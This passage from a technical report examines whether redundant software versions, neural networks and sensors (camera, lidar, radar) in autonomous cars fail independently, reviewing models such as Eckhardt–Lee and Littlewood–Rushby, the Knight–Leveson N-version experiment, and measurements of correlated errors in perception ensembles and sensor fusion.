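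The model also applies to neural networks if the population is all the networks that a given training procedure could produce. Engineers who train five networks on the same images, each from a different random starting point, sample five members of that population. Images unlike anything in the training data will be hard for most of them.

The model describes averages, however, and a particular pair of versions may overlap less or more than the average pair. Littlewood and colleagues accept that a specific system may achieve independence or even negative correlation, but they know of no simple way to set an upper limit on its correlation in advance.

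### Deliberately different methods

The Eckhardt–Lee model assumes that all versions come from one population, for which the same demands are hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended it to developers who have to use different methods, a policy known as forced diversity. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the probability of a joint failure is

p_AB = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

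The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood draws the same conclusion for physical equipment in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, where the difficulty comes from the environment. Components fail together because conditions such as heat or vibration vary, and bad conditions affect all of them.

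In the example above, suppose method A has trouble with one obstacle in 1,000, method B has trouble with a different one in 1,000, and each misses 10 per cent of its hard obstacles. If the two groups of hard obstacles do not overlap, the channels never miss the same obstacle. But if one in 100 of A's hard obstacles is also hard for B, both channels miss 10⁻⁵ × 0.1² = 10⁻⁷ of all obstacles. This rate is a hundred times lower than for two versions from the same population and ten times higher than under independence. To match independence, the overlap must shrink to one in 1,000 of the hard obstacles.

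A camera paired with a radar is an obvious case of forced diversity, but the model shows only that such a pair can fail together less often than it would if the two sensors failed independently. Whether it does depends on how many rare obstacles both sensors miss, which the formula cannot determine.

Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to distribute methods among the channels for certain systems in which one working channel is enough. They found no comparably simple rule for two-out-of-three systems, except under conditions that nobody can verify in practice. The theory is therefore less useful to designers who choose majority voting to limit false alarms.

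### A complex channel with a simple one

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two protection systems. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, far too many to plausibly claim that the software has no faults, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand of at most 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and an assessor might well believe that its design has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby worked out how to use such a belief in a calculation.

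Let p be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and u the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect was settled when its designers finished work, so it does not depend on which demand happens to arrive. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

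probability of system failure ≤ p × u

If p is 10⁻³ and the assessor puts u at 1 per cent, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand that A fails on, but it does not assume that the channels fail independently.

In practice, assessors do not know p and u exactly, and their uncertainty can reintroduce dependence. Suppose an assessor thinks the supplier of both channels is equally likely to be careful, with p = 0.0002 and u = 0.002, or careless, with p = 0.0018 and u = 0.018. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the product is 1.64 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under assumptions they consider plausible, a bound that accounts for this dependence requires only three estimated values. They also extend the method to false alarms, which the second channel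 can make more frequent, and to simple monitors for complex aircraft systems.

Few perception components could serve as channel B. The evidence of perfection that Littlewood and Rushby suggest includes a formal specification and a proof that the software satisfies it, and nobody can write a formal specification of what a pedestrian looks like. A monitor that compares a planned path with measured distances is a better candidate, but it depends on those measurements. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data. That software had no diverse backup, and they conclude that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

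Popov later examined what happens when assessors update such pessimistic estimates with test results. If neither channel fails in the tests, the estimates stay pessimistic. Other results can make them too optimistic or useless. In one case, failures of channel A alone lead to the conclusion that the system is certainly perfect. The pessimistic assumption is that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so a single demand on which A fails and B works would prove that B is perfect. That conclusion is unwarranted, because B may still have a fault that other demands would trigger.

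Popov also compared recording only whether the whole system worked in each test with recording the result of each channel. The system-level record can lead to more optimistic predictions, even when nothing has failed, and predictions based on it respond badly when the supposedly perfect channel fails. Assessors who rely on the perfection argument should therefore record each channel's results separately and, before testing, check how a channel failure would change their estimate.

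### The argument for independent sensing systems

Mobileye and its parent company, Intel, have argued, by multiplying probabilities, that a self-driving car needs far less test driving than its safety target suggests. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a target probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour that a sensing mistake causes an accident. Testing a complete system against that target would take more than a billion hours, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars. The paper proposes three subsystems based on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous.

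One analysis of majority voting among three subsystems uses a weaker assumption than full independence. It assumes that any two subsystems make the same kind of mistake together with a probability of at most cp², where p bounds each subsystem's probability of that mistake and c is a constant. Since there are three pairs, the majority misses a danger with a probability of at most 3cp². Including false alarms doubles this bound to 6cp². The analysis concludes that about 10⁵ examples per subsystem are enough, instead of 10⁹.

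The conclusion depends on c, and "approximate" independence is a much stricter condition here than it sounds. With p = 10⁻⁵, the bound is 6c × 10⁻¹⁰, so c can be at most about 1.7 for the car to meet the target. Since c is roughly 1 + ρ/p, where ρ is the correlation, ρ must stay below 0.000007. At a correlation of 0.01, c would be about 1,000, and any two subsystems would miss the same danger with a probability of about 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is already 100 times the target for the whole car.

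Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support the assumption with examples from physics. They cite radar's advantage in bad weather and note that metal objects that confuse radar are unlikely to confuse a camera. They expect fog to cause different errors in cameras and lidar, with the camera missing objects and the lidar reporting ghosts. But fog also weakens the lidar's signal, so both sensors can miss the same distant obstacle. Their argument is stronger for conditions that a sensor can recognize, such as heavy fog, because the affected subsystem would report that high speed is dangerous and the car would slow down. A network that does not recognize an overturned truck gives no such warning. They do not provide a measurement of c for any of these examples.

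Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, makes a similar case for two subsystems, one with cameras only and one with radar and lidar. Each must be able to drive the car alone. Weast puts a human driver's chance of an injury accident at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If each subsystem were only as safe as a human driver, the probability of both failing in the same hour would be 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, 50,000 times lower than the human's. To reach a target of one dangerous failure in 10⁷ hours, Weast proposes two subsystems that each fail once in 10⁴ hours. Under independence, they fail together once in 10⁸ hours, ten times better than the target.

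With the correlated formula, the same pair looks quite different.

| Correlation ρ | Average time between joint failures | Compared with the target of 10⁷ hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million hours | 10 times better |
| 0.0009 | 10 million hours | just meets it |
| 0.01 | about 1 million hours | 10 times worse |
| 0.6 | about 17,000 hours | 600 times worse |

To meet the target, the radar and lidar subsystem must fail in at most one in 1,000 of the hours in which the camera subsystem fails. Engineers would need to observe thousands of camera failures to measure such a small proportion. At one failure per 10⁴ hours, observing just a thousand would take 10 million hours of driving, and the argument was meant to avoid driving on that scale. Weast states that the subsystems are independent but offers no data on how often they fail together.

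The calculation multiplies hourly failure rates, which counts two failures in the same hour as simultaneous. This is too pessimistic if each failure lasts only a second. Weast also equates 10 million hours at 30 miles per hour with 30 billion miles, when the correct figure is 300 million. Testing the complete car would therefore take one-hundredth of the miles the paper suggests, though it would still be a very large task.

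Weast also treats false alarms as a comfort issue, as long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider hard braking at high speed dangerous when a car is behind. Their view seems more prudent, and it matters for systems with two subsystems, which cannot form a majority when they disagree. Braking on a report from either subsystem roughly doubles the false alarms, while waiting for both roughly doubles the misses.

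In *AV safety demands true redundancy*, Mobileye quotes its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, who compares the two subsystems to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket and asks how likely both are to crash at once. The comparison works for software crashes with unrelated causes. But an unusual obstacle can make both subsystems fail together, just as both phones lose reception in the same tunnel.

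Mobileye has since extended the idea to questions that have no yes-or-no answer, such as where the lane is, for which three different answers would give no majority. In the slides *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose a primary system that estimates the lane, a guardian that checks whether the estimate is valid, and a fallback that supplies another estimate if the guardian rejects the first. The car gets a wrong lane only if at least two of the three fail, so the probability of an error is again of the order of p². They state that the three must fail independently for this to hold.

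They also contain an argument against early fusion, based on a simplified mathematical example. A network trained on all sensors at once first learns from those that are easy to interpret, then makes hardly any progress on the difficult one for a very long time, and its error rate stays near p. Three networks trained separately and combined by majority vote reach p². The example assumes that sensor errors are independent, so it supports separate training but does not show that real sensors would achieve this gain.

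### Four architectures for a highway pilot

The models described so far treat each demand separately. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) instead models thousands of hours of operation, during which parts fail, for a car that drives itself on motorways without human supervision. In the model, each complex part, such as a complete driving channel or a monitor, fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and each simple part, such as a voter, at 10⁻⁶. In the basic scenario, 12.5 per cent of a complex part's failure rate comes from common causes. A failed part produces wrong output in 30 per cent of cases and no output in the rest. If the system cannot decide what to do, the car attempts an emergency stop, which succeeds 85 per cent of the time.

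The table compares four architectures over periods of up to 35,000 hours. Triple modular redundancy appears twice because its results depend strongly on how often working channels disagree.

| Architecture | Arrangement | Ability to keep driving | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple redundancy, rare disagreement | Three complete driving channels with a majority vote | Among the best | High at first, then declines |
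| Triple redundancy, frequent disagreement | The same | Worst | Worst |
| Layer-wise checking | A main system and a backup, each with its own checker | Good | Best |
| Channel-wise checking | A main system and a backup with one monitor for both | Low, because the car stops after any failure | Second best overall |
| AD-EYE | A main system, a supervisor that sets limits for it, and a backup | Medium | Below channel-wise checking |

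Two sound channels with different software may disagree because they choose different but equally safe paths, leaving the voters without a majority. In the worst case that Drago and colleagues considered, this happened at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the failure rate of a channel. Each time, the car had to attempt an emergency stop, which had a 15 per cent chance of failure. Designers who make channels more diverse to avoid common failures may therefore lose part of the gain to disagreement.

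An architecture that keeps the vehicle driving after a failure also allows more time for a second failure. Over an unlimited period, AD-EYE and channel-wise checking were the most likely to end in a safe stop, and layer-wise checking no longer ranked first.

Drago and colleagues included some common-cause failures in their models, varying the common-cause share from 5 per cent to an upper value given as 20 per cent in one place and 15 in another. Neither the ranking by average time to failure nor the proportion of cases that ended safely changed. The cars ran longer when more failures had a common cause. The total failure rate of each part was fixed, so a larger common share meant fewer separate breakdowns, though each one disabled more parts.

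Common causes still matter, but the lack of repairs in the models hides their effect. At 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, a channel has about a 30 per cent chance of failing within 35,000 hours, so two channels will often both be broken without any common cause. If a workshop repaired the first failure within days, independent double failures would become rare and common causes would account for most of the remaining risk.

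The failure rates are preliminary estimates, based partly on guidelines from an industry working group, and nobody has checked the results against real cars. Drago and colleagues therefore present the results as a comparison of designs, not as predictions. The models also assume that a failed part stays broken. A network that overlooks a pedestrian in dark clothes works normally again a moment later and has no fault to repair, so the ranking of designs may not hold for recognition failures.

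## Experiments with several programs or networks on the same input

To use the formulas in the previous section, an engineer needs to know how often two channels fail on the same demand. Researchers can measure this by giving several programs or networks the same inputs, comparing each output with the correct answer, and counting the inputs on which more than one output is wrong. They compare that count with the number expected if failures were independent.

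### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification. The programs run in parallel, and a voter outputs the majority's answer. Designers hope that teams working separately will make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California. Each student wrote a program for a simple missile defence system. The program had to check simulated radar echoes against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the task with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would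 not remove the same faults from every program.

All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs, and a thoroughly tested 28th program supplied the correct answers. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

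The overlap varied greatly between pairs, as these four examples show. Each pairs a Virginia program with a California one.

| Programs | Failures of each | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 and 24 | 2,297 and 260 | 0.6 | 0 |

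Program 20 failed every time program 8 did, which gives a correlation of about 0.59. Even with a perfect rule for choosing between their answers, this pair would fail as often as program 8 alone.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. To check whether three points lie on a line, some students tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of those same inputs. The researchers did not blame the specification for these faults. Different people found the same parts of the task hard, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes.

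### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used small programs, a casual development process and too few acceptance tests. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, programmers wrote six versions in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

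Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the critics at length but is still one side's account. They mainly argued that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults does not measure joint failures. The Los Angeles group had published no failure rates. Knight and Leveson also argued that the group's specification, at 64 pages compared with six for their own, prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ.

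The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic wanted to count a vote as failed only if a majority gave the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson also counted votes that produced no answer, since otherwise a program that always stopped without an answer would count as perfectly reliable.

The best evidence from outside the two groups comes from a NASA-led project, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions of the same program, and these ran on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the project's method was close to the one used in Los Angeles, one of the critics took part, and the results again contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently.

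Voting still reduced failures in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's data, a vote among three versions failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000, some 17 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million. In the NASA data, voting reduced failures by a factor of 30.

The critics may still be right that a stricter process reduces joint failures. When Knight and Leveson replied, nobody had tested this by having programmers solve the same problem under different processes. In 2005, Cai, Lyu (who had been one of the critics) and Vouk still called fault correlation a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

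### Programs written by language models

Writing N versions costs about N times as much as writing one, so the method was long limited mostly to safety-critical systems. According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026), language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with the method again.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and recorded which other tests the remaining programs failed. On average, 66 per cent of program pairs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. For extreme inputs, such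 as the largest permitted values, the figure was 72 per cent.

A single program passed all tests in 88 per cent of cases, a majority vote among three in 90 per cent, and a vote among five in 91 per cent. These gains are less than half of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all versions came from the same language model, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

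Sets of five programs from one language model were 94 per cent reliable, compared with 91 per cent for sets from several models. More programs from strong models passed the basic tests, so strong models probably supplied more of the single-model sets. If so, the quality of their programs outweighed the lack of diversity.

The twelve models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, whose programs should fail less often. It is less clear that their failures would be more independent. In this experiment, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests.

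### Neural networks that classify the same pictures

Neural networks can share training data, an architecture (the arrangement of their layers) and a method for setting the random values from which training starts. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) varied these three factors separately. They trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset, and animals and machines in small colour images from the CIFAR10 dataset. They ran each combination ten times.

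They varied the architecture by adding a layer to one of the networks, and varied the starting values by using two standard methods of drawing them. Neither change moved the correlation by more than about 0.01. Training the two networks on separate halves of the data had a larger effect. The last column of the table is an estimate from the formula p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Pictures | Training data | Correlation of errors | Average accuracy | Both networks wrong |
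|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Same | 0.71 | 91% | about 6.5% |
| Letters | Separate | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | about 6.4% |
| Animals and machines | Same | 0.73–0.74 | 72% | about 22% |
| Animals and machines | Separate | 0.65–0.66 | 66% | about 26% |

Training on separate data lowered the correlation, but accuracy was also lower, even though every network had the same amount of training data. As a result, the two letter networks were both wrong on the same input about as often as before, and the two CIFAR10 networks were both wrong more often. An engineer who compared the pairs by correlation alone would have chosen the worse pair for CIFAR10.

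If the correlation arose only because some pictures are harder than others, it should disappear among pictures of equal difficulty. To check this, Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the pictures into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were about them. The correlation in the most uncertain group was lower, between 0.23 and 0.45, but still too high for independence. In the groups with the least uncertainty it was close to 1, so the networks shared nearly all of their few errors there. Uncertainty is only a rough measure of difficulty, so differences in difficulty within each group may explain part of the remaining correlation.

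### Training networks to fail separately

Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks together with a penalty for repeating each other's errors. For two letter networks, a mild penalty reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of their combined answer by almost one percentage point, from 93.5 per cent. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but largely because the networks made additional errors, and their average accuracy fell from over 91 per cent to about 72 per cent.

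With five networks, the effect depended on the voting rule. The last row of the table is from a different experiment, in which each network received a view of a three-dimensional handwritten digit from a different angle. The views were a simplified stand-in for different sensors.

| Five networks | Mean correlation | At least one correct | At least three correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, trained separately | 0.67 | 96% | 92% |
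| Letters, moderate penalty | 0.53 | 97% | 90% |
| Letters, strong penalty | 0.43 | 93% | 64% |
| Digits, five views, trained separately | 0.24 | 97% | 82% |

The moderate penalty helped slightly if one correct network was enough, but hurt if a majority had to be correct. Even at its best, it left the networks' errors far from independent. Five independent networks that each misread 9 per cent of letters would all be wrong on about six letters in a million, whereas the separately trained networks were all wrong on about four in a hundred.

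The different views helped much more. Single networks recognized between 70 and 82 per cent of the digits, and adding up the probabilities from all five raised the accuracy to 89 per cent. Adding up the probabilities of the letter networks raised their accuracy only from 91 to 92 per cent. The penalty did not improve digit recognition further. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the views, because the digit networks were individually weaker and had a different task. Gottschalk and colleagues also caution that the results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

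### Coverage and certainty

In these experiments, each picture had one correct label. A camera image from a road may contain many objects, so a detector can be right about some and wrong about others. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose two measures for sets of such detectors. For each image, they list all real objects and all false alarms from any detector, and then calculate

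coverage = 1 − (items on which all detectors are wrong) / (all items)

certainty = 1 − (items on which at least one detector is wrong) / (all items)

Both values are then averaged over all images.

Suppose an image shows four pedestrians. Detectors A and B both find the first two, only A finds the third, and neither finds the fourth. B also reports a litter bin as a pedestrian. Both detectors are wrong about one of these five items, the fourth pedestrian, so coverage is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. At least one detector is wrong about three of them, the third and fourth pedestrians and the bin, so certainty is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

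According to Nagao and Machida, the reliability of any voting rule lies between these two values. In the example, a rule that accepts every report finds three pedestrians but also accepts the bin, so it is right about three of the five items. A rule that requires agreement rejects the bin but misses the third pedestrian, so it is also right about three. To reach 0.8, a rule would have to accept A's report of the third pedestrian and reject B's report of the bin, but each report has one vote, so the votes alone cannot distinguish them.

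The upper limit applies to rules that combine finished answers. A rule that adds confidence scores can do better, for instance if both detectors gave the fourth pedestrian a score just below their reporting thresholds.

Nagao and Machida tested the measures on 2,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA. Using five different detectors instead of one raised coverage from 0.81 to 0.96 and lowered certainty from 0.81 to 0.63. They also tried a single detector with five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart, which raised coverage only to 0.90. Unlike in the digit experiment, different views of the scene were not obviously the best source of diversity. But the outer cameras were at a disadvantage, because the researchers scored every camera against the objects visible from the central one.

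The detectors' design clearly affected their joint coverage. FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures, had a joint coverage of 0.93, while two detectors from the YOLO family, YOLOv5n and YOLOv8n, reached only 0.84. This seems to contradict Gottschalk and colleagues, who found that architecture hardly mattered, but their two architectures differed by only one layer. Calling two architectures different can therefore mean very little in a safety argument unless somebody measures how much their errors overlap.

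### An ensemble or one better network

High coverage does not guarantee that an ensemble performs better than its best member. Nagao and Machida also calculated mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1 that rewards correct detections and penalizes false alarms. The best single detector they report, RetinaNet, scored 0.588. They tried all 35 sets of three from seven detectors under three voting rules, and only one of the 105 results was higher, at 0.593. A majority vote among four detectors scored 0.609, but adding a fifth lowered the score to 0.559.

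FCOS and SSD had the highest coverage of any pair, but when the system accepted every detection from either, the score was 0.551, against 0.570 for FCOS alone. SSD had the lowest score of the five detectors whose individual scores are known. It found some objects that FCOS missed, but the voting rule could not distinguish these correct detections from SSD's errors.

Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, obtained a similar result for three networks that classify German traffic signs. They calculated weights from half of a standard set of 12,630 test pictures, giving higher weights to networks whose errors were less dangerous, and evaluated the networks on the other half. A severe error is one that could cause a serious accident, such as reading a 30 km/h limit as 80.

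| Network or voting rule | Accuracy | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 |
| Sum of the networks' probabilities | 98.32% | 14 |
| Weighted sum of probabilities | 98.40% | 11 |

The majority vote was less accurate than EfficientNetB0 alone. This may be partly because the system used the answer of AlexNet, the weakest network, when all three disagreed. Adding up probabilities worked better because it gave more weight to more confident predictions. But the weighted sum classified about 17 more of the 6,315 pictures correctly than EfficientNetB0 and made only six fewer severe errors. A single random split of the test pictures is weak evidence for such a small difference.

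None of these experiments compared an ensemble with a single larger network given the same total computing time, so they do not show which is the better use of that time. They do support comparing an ensemble with its best member before adopting it, since a comparison with the average member can make the gain look much larger than it is.

### Voting when networks are damaged

An ensemble can also protect against damage to a network that worked well when it was installed. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) consider attacks and memory faults that change a network's internal values. A damaged network may keep producing outputs, but less accurate ones. Their remedy combines voting with reloading one network from a safe copy at regular intervals, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem.

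Researchers trained three networks on traffic signs. On average, the errors that two networks shared made up 44 per cent of the errors of whichever network made more. The researchers then damaged the networks artificially, which cut their accuracy from 92–96 per cent to 75–77 per cent. They fed the results into a mathematical model in which damage occurs after about 25 minutes on average and the system renews a network every five minutes. Renewal raised the calculated reliability from 85 to 92 per cent for one network, from 94 to 97 per cent for two, and from 90 to 95 per cent for three.

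Two networks ranked above three because the model treats a missing answer as safe. If two networks disagree, the system gives no answer, but with three, two wrong networks can outvote the correct one. Knight and Leveson's definition would count a missing answer as a failure, which seems more sensible for a car approaching a stop sign. The ranking therefore applies only to systems that can safely wait for another image.

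Wen and colleagues also tested three sizes of the YOLOv5 detector in CARLA, on eight routes with five runs each. They sped up the damage so that a network lasted about eight seconds on average. The car crashed in 33 of 40 runs without renewal and in none with renewal every three seconds. On one route, they tried longer intervals, and the car crashed in one of five runs with renewal every five seconds and in three of five with renewal every nine seconds.

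The difference between 33 crashes and none is too large to be chance, although 40 runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 7 per cent. Every run used three networks, so the experiment supports renewal but does not show how much the redundancy contributed. Renewal restores only what the network could originally do.

### Frequent errors and rare ones

The networks in these experiments make errors far more often than a safety bound would allow, so their joint errors are easy to count. The letter networks misread about one picture in ten. If a pair of networks failed together on only one picture in 100,000, the roughly 65,600 pictures available for testing would contain less than one joint failure on average.

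A correlation measured on frequent errors may not hold for rare ones. The correlation would rise if better training removed the everyday errors and left only unusual images that every network gets wrong. The higher overlap on extreme inputs in Nogueira and colleagues' data gives some support to this possibility. But the remaining errors could also differ from network to network, which would lower the correlation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software.

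Simulators can supply more images, but they may make the correlation between detectors' failures look higher or lower than it is. Detectors trained on real photographs might all fail on the same artificial-looking surface, which would exaggerate the correlation. A simulator that leaves out dirt on the lens or an unusual vehicle would make the correlation look too low. Nagao and Machida took all their images from one simulated town and say their results may not apply to other data.

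## Experiments with different kinds of sensor

Conditions that make a camera fail may not affect a lidar or a radar. To measure how much using different kinds of sensor helps, researchers remove or corrupt one sensor's data in recorded drives and compare what the software detects before and after.

### What defeats each sensor

At night a camera has little light to record, and low sun can wash out part of the image. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but it may miss dark or distant surfaces if they return too little of the laser light.

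The particles in fog, spray and smoke scatter light, which weakens both the camera image and the lidar signal. Car radar loses little signal because its radio waves are a few millimetres long, much longer than most of these particles are wide. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) calls radar inherently resilient to poor visibility. However, Paek and Kong (2025) point out in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* that even 4D radar, which measures height as well as distance, direction and speed, has a fairly low angular resolution. It may therefore fail to separate a pedestrian from a parked car beside them.

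| Sensor | What it measures | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour | Darkness, glare, fog, spray, smoke, dirt or snow on the lens |
| Lidar | Distance and direction of surfaces | Fog, spray, smoke, heavy rain or snow, direct sunlight, dirt on its window, dark surfaces |
| Radar | Distance, direction and relative speed | Weak reflectors, echoes off several surfaces, objects close together, wet snow on its cover |

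Wet snow or mud can cover all three sensors. A van that hides a child from the camera usually hides the child from the other sensors too, because all three are mounted in much the same place. *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* (Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues, 2020) introduces the term "incomplete redundancy" in analysing sensors whose data overlap only partly and whose performance changes with the surroundings. A car may have three sensors that can detect an obstacle straight ahead on a clear day, but only one that can detect an obstacle off to the side in fog.

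### Scores before and after damage

Many of these experiments use nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. The usual score is again mean average precision, given here as a percentage. Engineers can use it to measure how much accuracy a detector loses when a sensor deteriorates, but they cannot convert it into a probability of failure on demand.

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, tested a widely used detector that combines camera and lidar. They blurred parts of the camera images, using patterns of real dirt on lenses, and imitated extreme weather by deleting 90 per cent of the lidar points at random. They did not retrain the detector.

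| Sensors in use | Undamaged | Dirty camera | Damaged lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 35.6% | 20.9% | – |
| Lidar | 64.7% | – | 34.1% |
| Camera and lidar | 68.5% | 65.7% | 50.1% |

The second sensor helped in every case. Even with a dirty camera, the combination scored slightly higher than undamaged lidar alone, and with damaged lidar it scored well above either sensor alone.

Lidar alone tolerated moderate losses, scoring 56.9 per cent with 60 per cent of the points deleted. Heavy losses affected distant objects most. In one example, the lidar-only detector found an object five samples late, when the car had come closer. At two samples per second, that is a delay of about 2.5 seconds. In the braking example at the start of this report, a single gap of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment was enough to cause a collision.

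Deleting points at random imitates fog only crudely, because fog weakens distant returns most and can add false points near the sensor. Kumar and colleagues also degraded the data from only one sensor at a time, whereas real fog affects both sensors.

In *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested six camera-lidar detectors on nuScenes with 16 kinds of damage, including double faults. Missing camera images and incomplete lidar readings each had little effect alone, but together they reduced the scores substantially. Is-Fusion, which scored highest on undamaged data, kept on average 62 per cent of its score under damage, while CMT, which scored slightly lower on undamaged data, kept 67 per cent. A purchaser who compares detectors only on undamaged data could therefore choose the less robust one.

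In simulated fog, the detectors performed about equally well at visibilities of 300 and 150 metres but deteriorated sharply at 50 metres. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for BEVFusion, the detector that Kumar and colleagues tested. Its score on a measure that also counts errors in position, size and speed fell from 0.70 to 0.65 and 0.60 in the two lighter grades of fog, and to 0.35 in the heaviest. If real fog has the same effect, results from light fog are a poor guide to performance in heavy fog, and the operating domain needs a visibility limit.

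### When a fused network depends on one sensor

Essl and colleagues also removed each sensor completely.

| Detector | Camera and lidar | Lidar only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9% | 56.4% | 1.1% |
| UniBEV | 64.2% | 58.2% | 35.0% |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.0% |

Without lidar, BEVFusion detected almost nothing, although its cameras worked perfectly. The camera-only version of BEVFusion scored 35.6 per cent in Kumar and colleagues' test, so the images still contained useful information, but the fused network could not use it without lidar.

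BEVFusion first turns the data from each sensor into a map of features, as if seen from above. It then joins the two maps, and further layers search the result for objects. (Engineers often call this feature-level fusion, but it counts as early fusion here because it happens before either sensor has its own list of objects.) Because lidar gives precise positions, the later layers learn to rely on it, and nothing in the training discourages this if lidar data is always present. A blank lidar map is then unlike anything in the training data, so the network detects objects less well. Paek and Kong describe this as a general weakness of what they call deeply coupled fusion, which is designed on the assumption that all sensors work. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) had already noted large drops in the performance of fused detectors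 without lidar.

Such a car has two sensors, but losing one disables both. With a separate detector for each sensor, it would still have had a mediocre camera channel.

Engineers can reduce a network's dependence on one sensor by sometimes withholding that sensor during training. Essl and colleagues trained SB-BEVFusion on a shuffled mixture of camera-only, lidar-only and combined data. *MambaFusion* (2026) removed sensors at random during training, with a probability of 15 per cent. Its detector kept 85 per cent of its score without the camera and 67 per cent without lidar, whereas BEVFusion kept 84 per cent without the camera and less than 2 per cent without lidar. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the training may not account for the whole difference.

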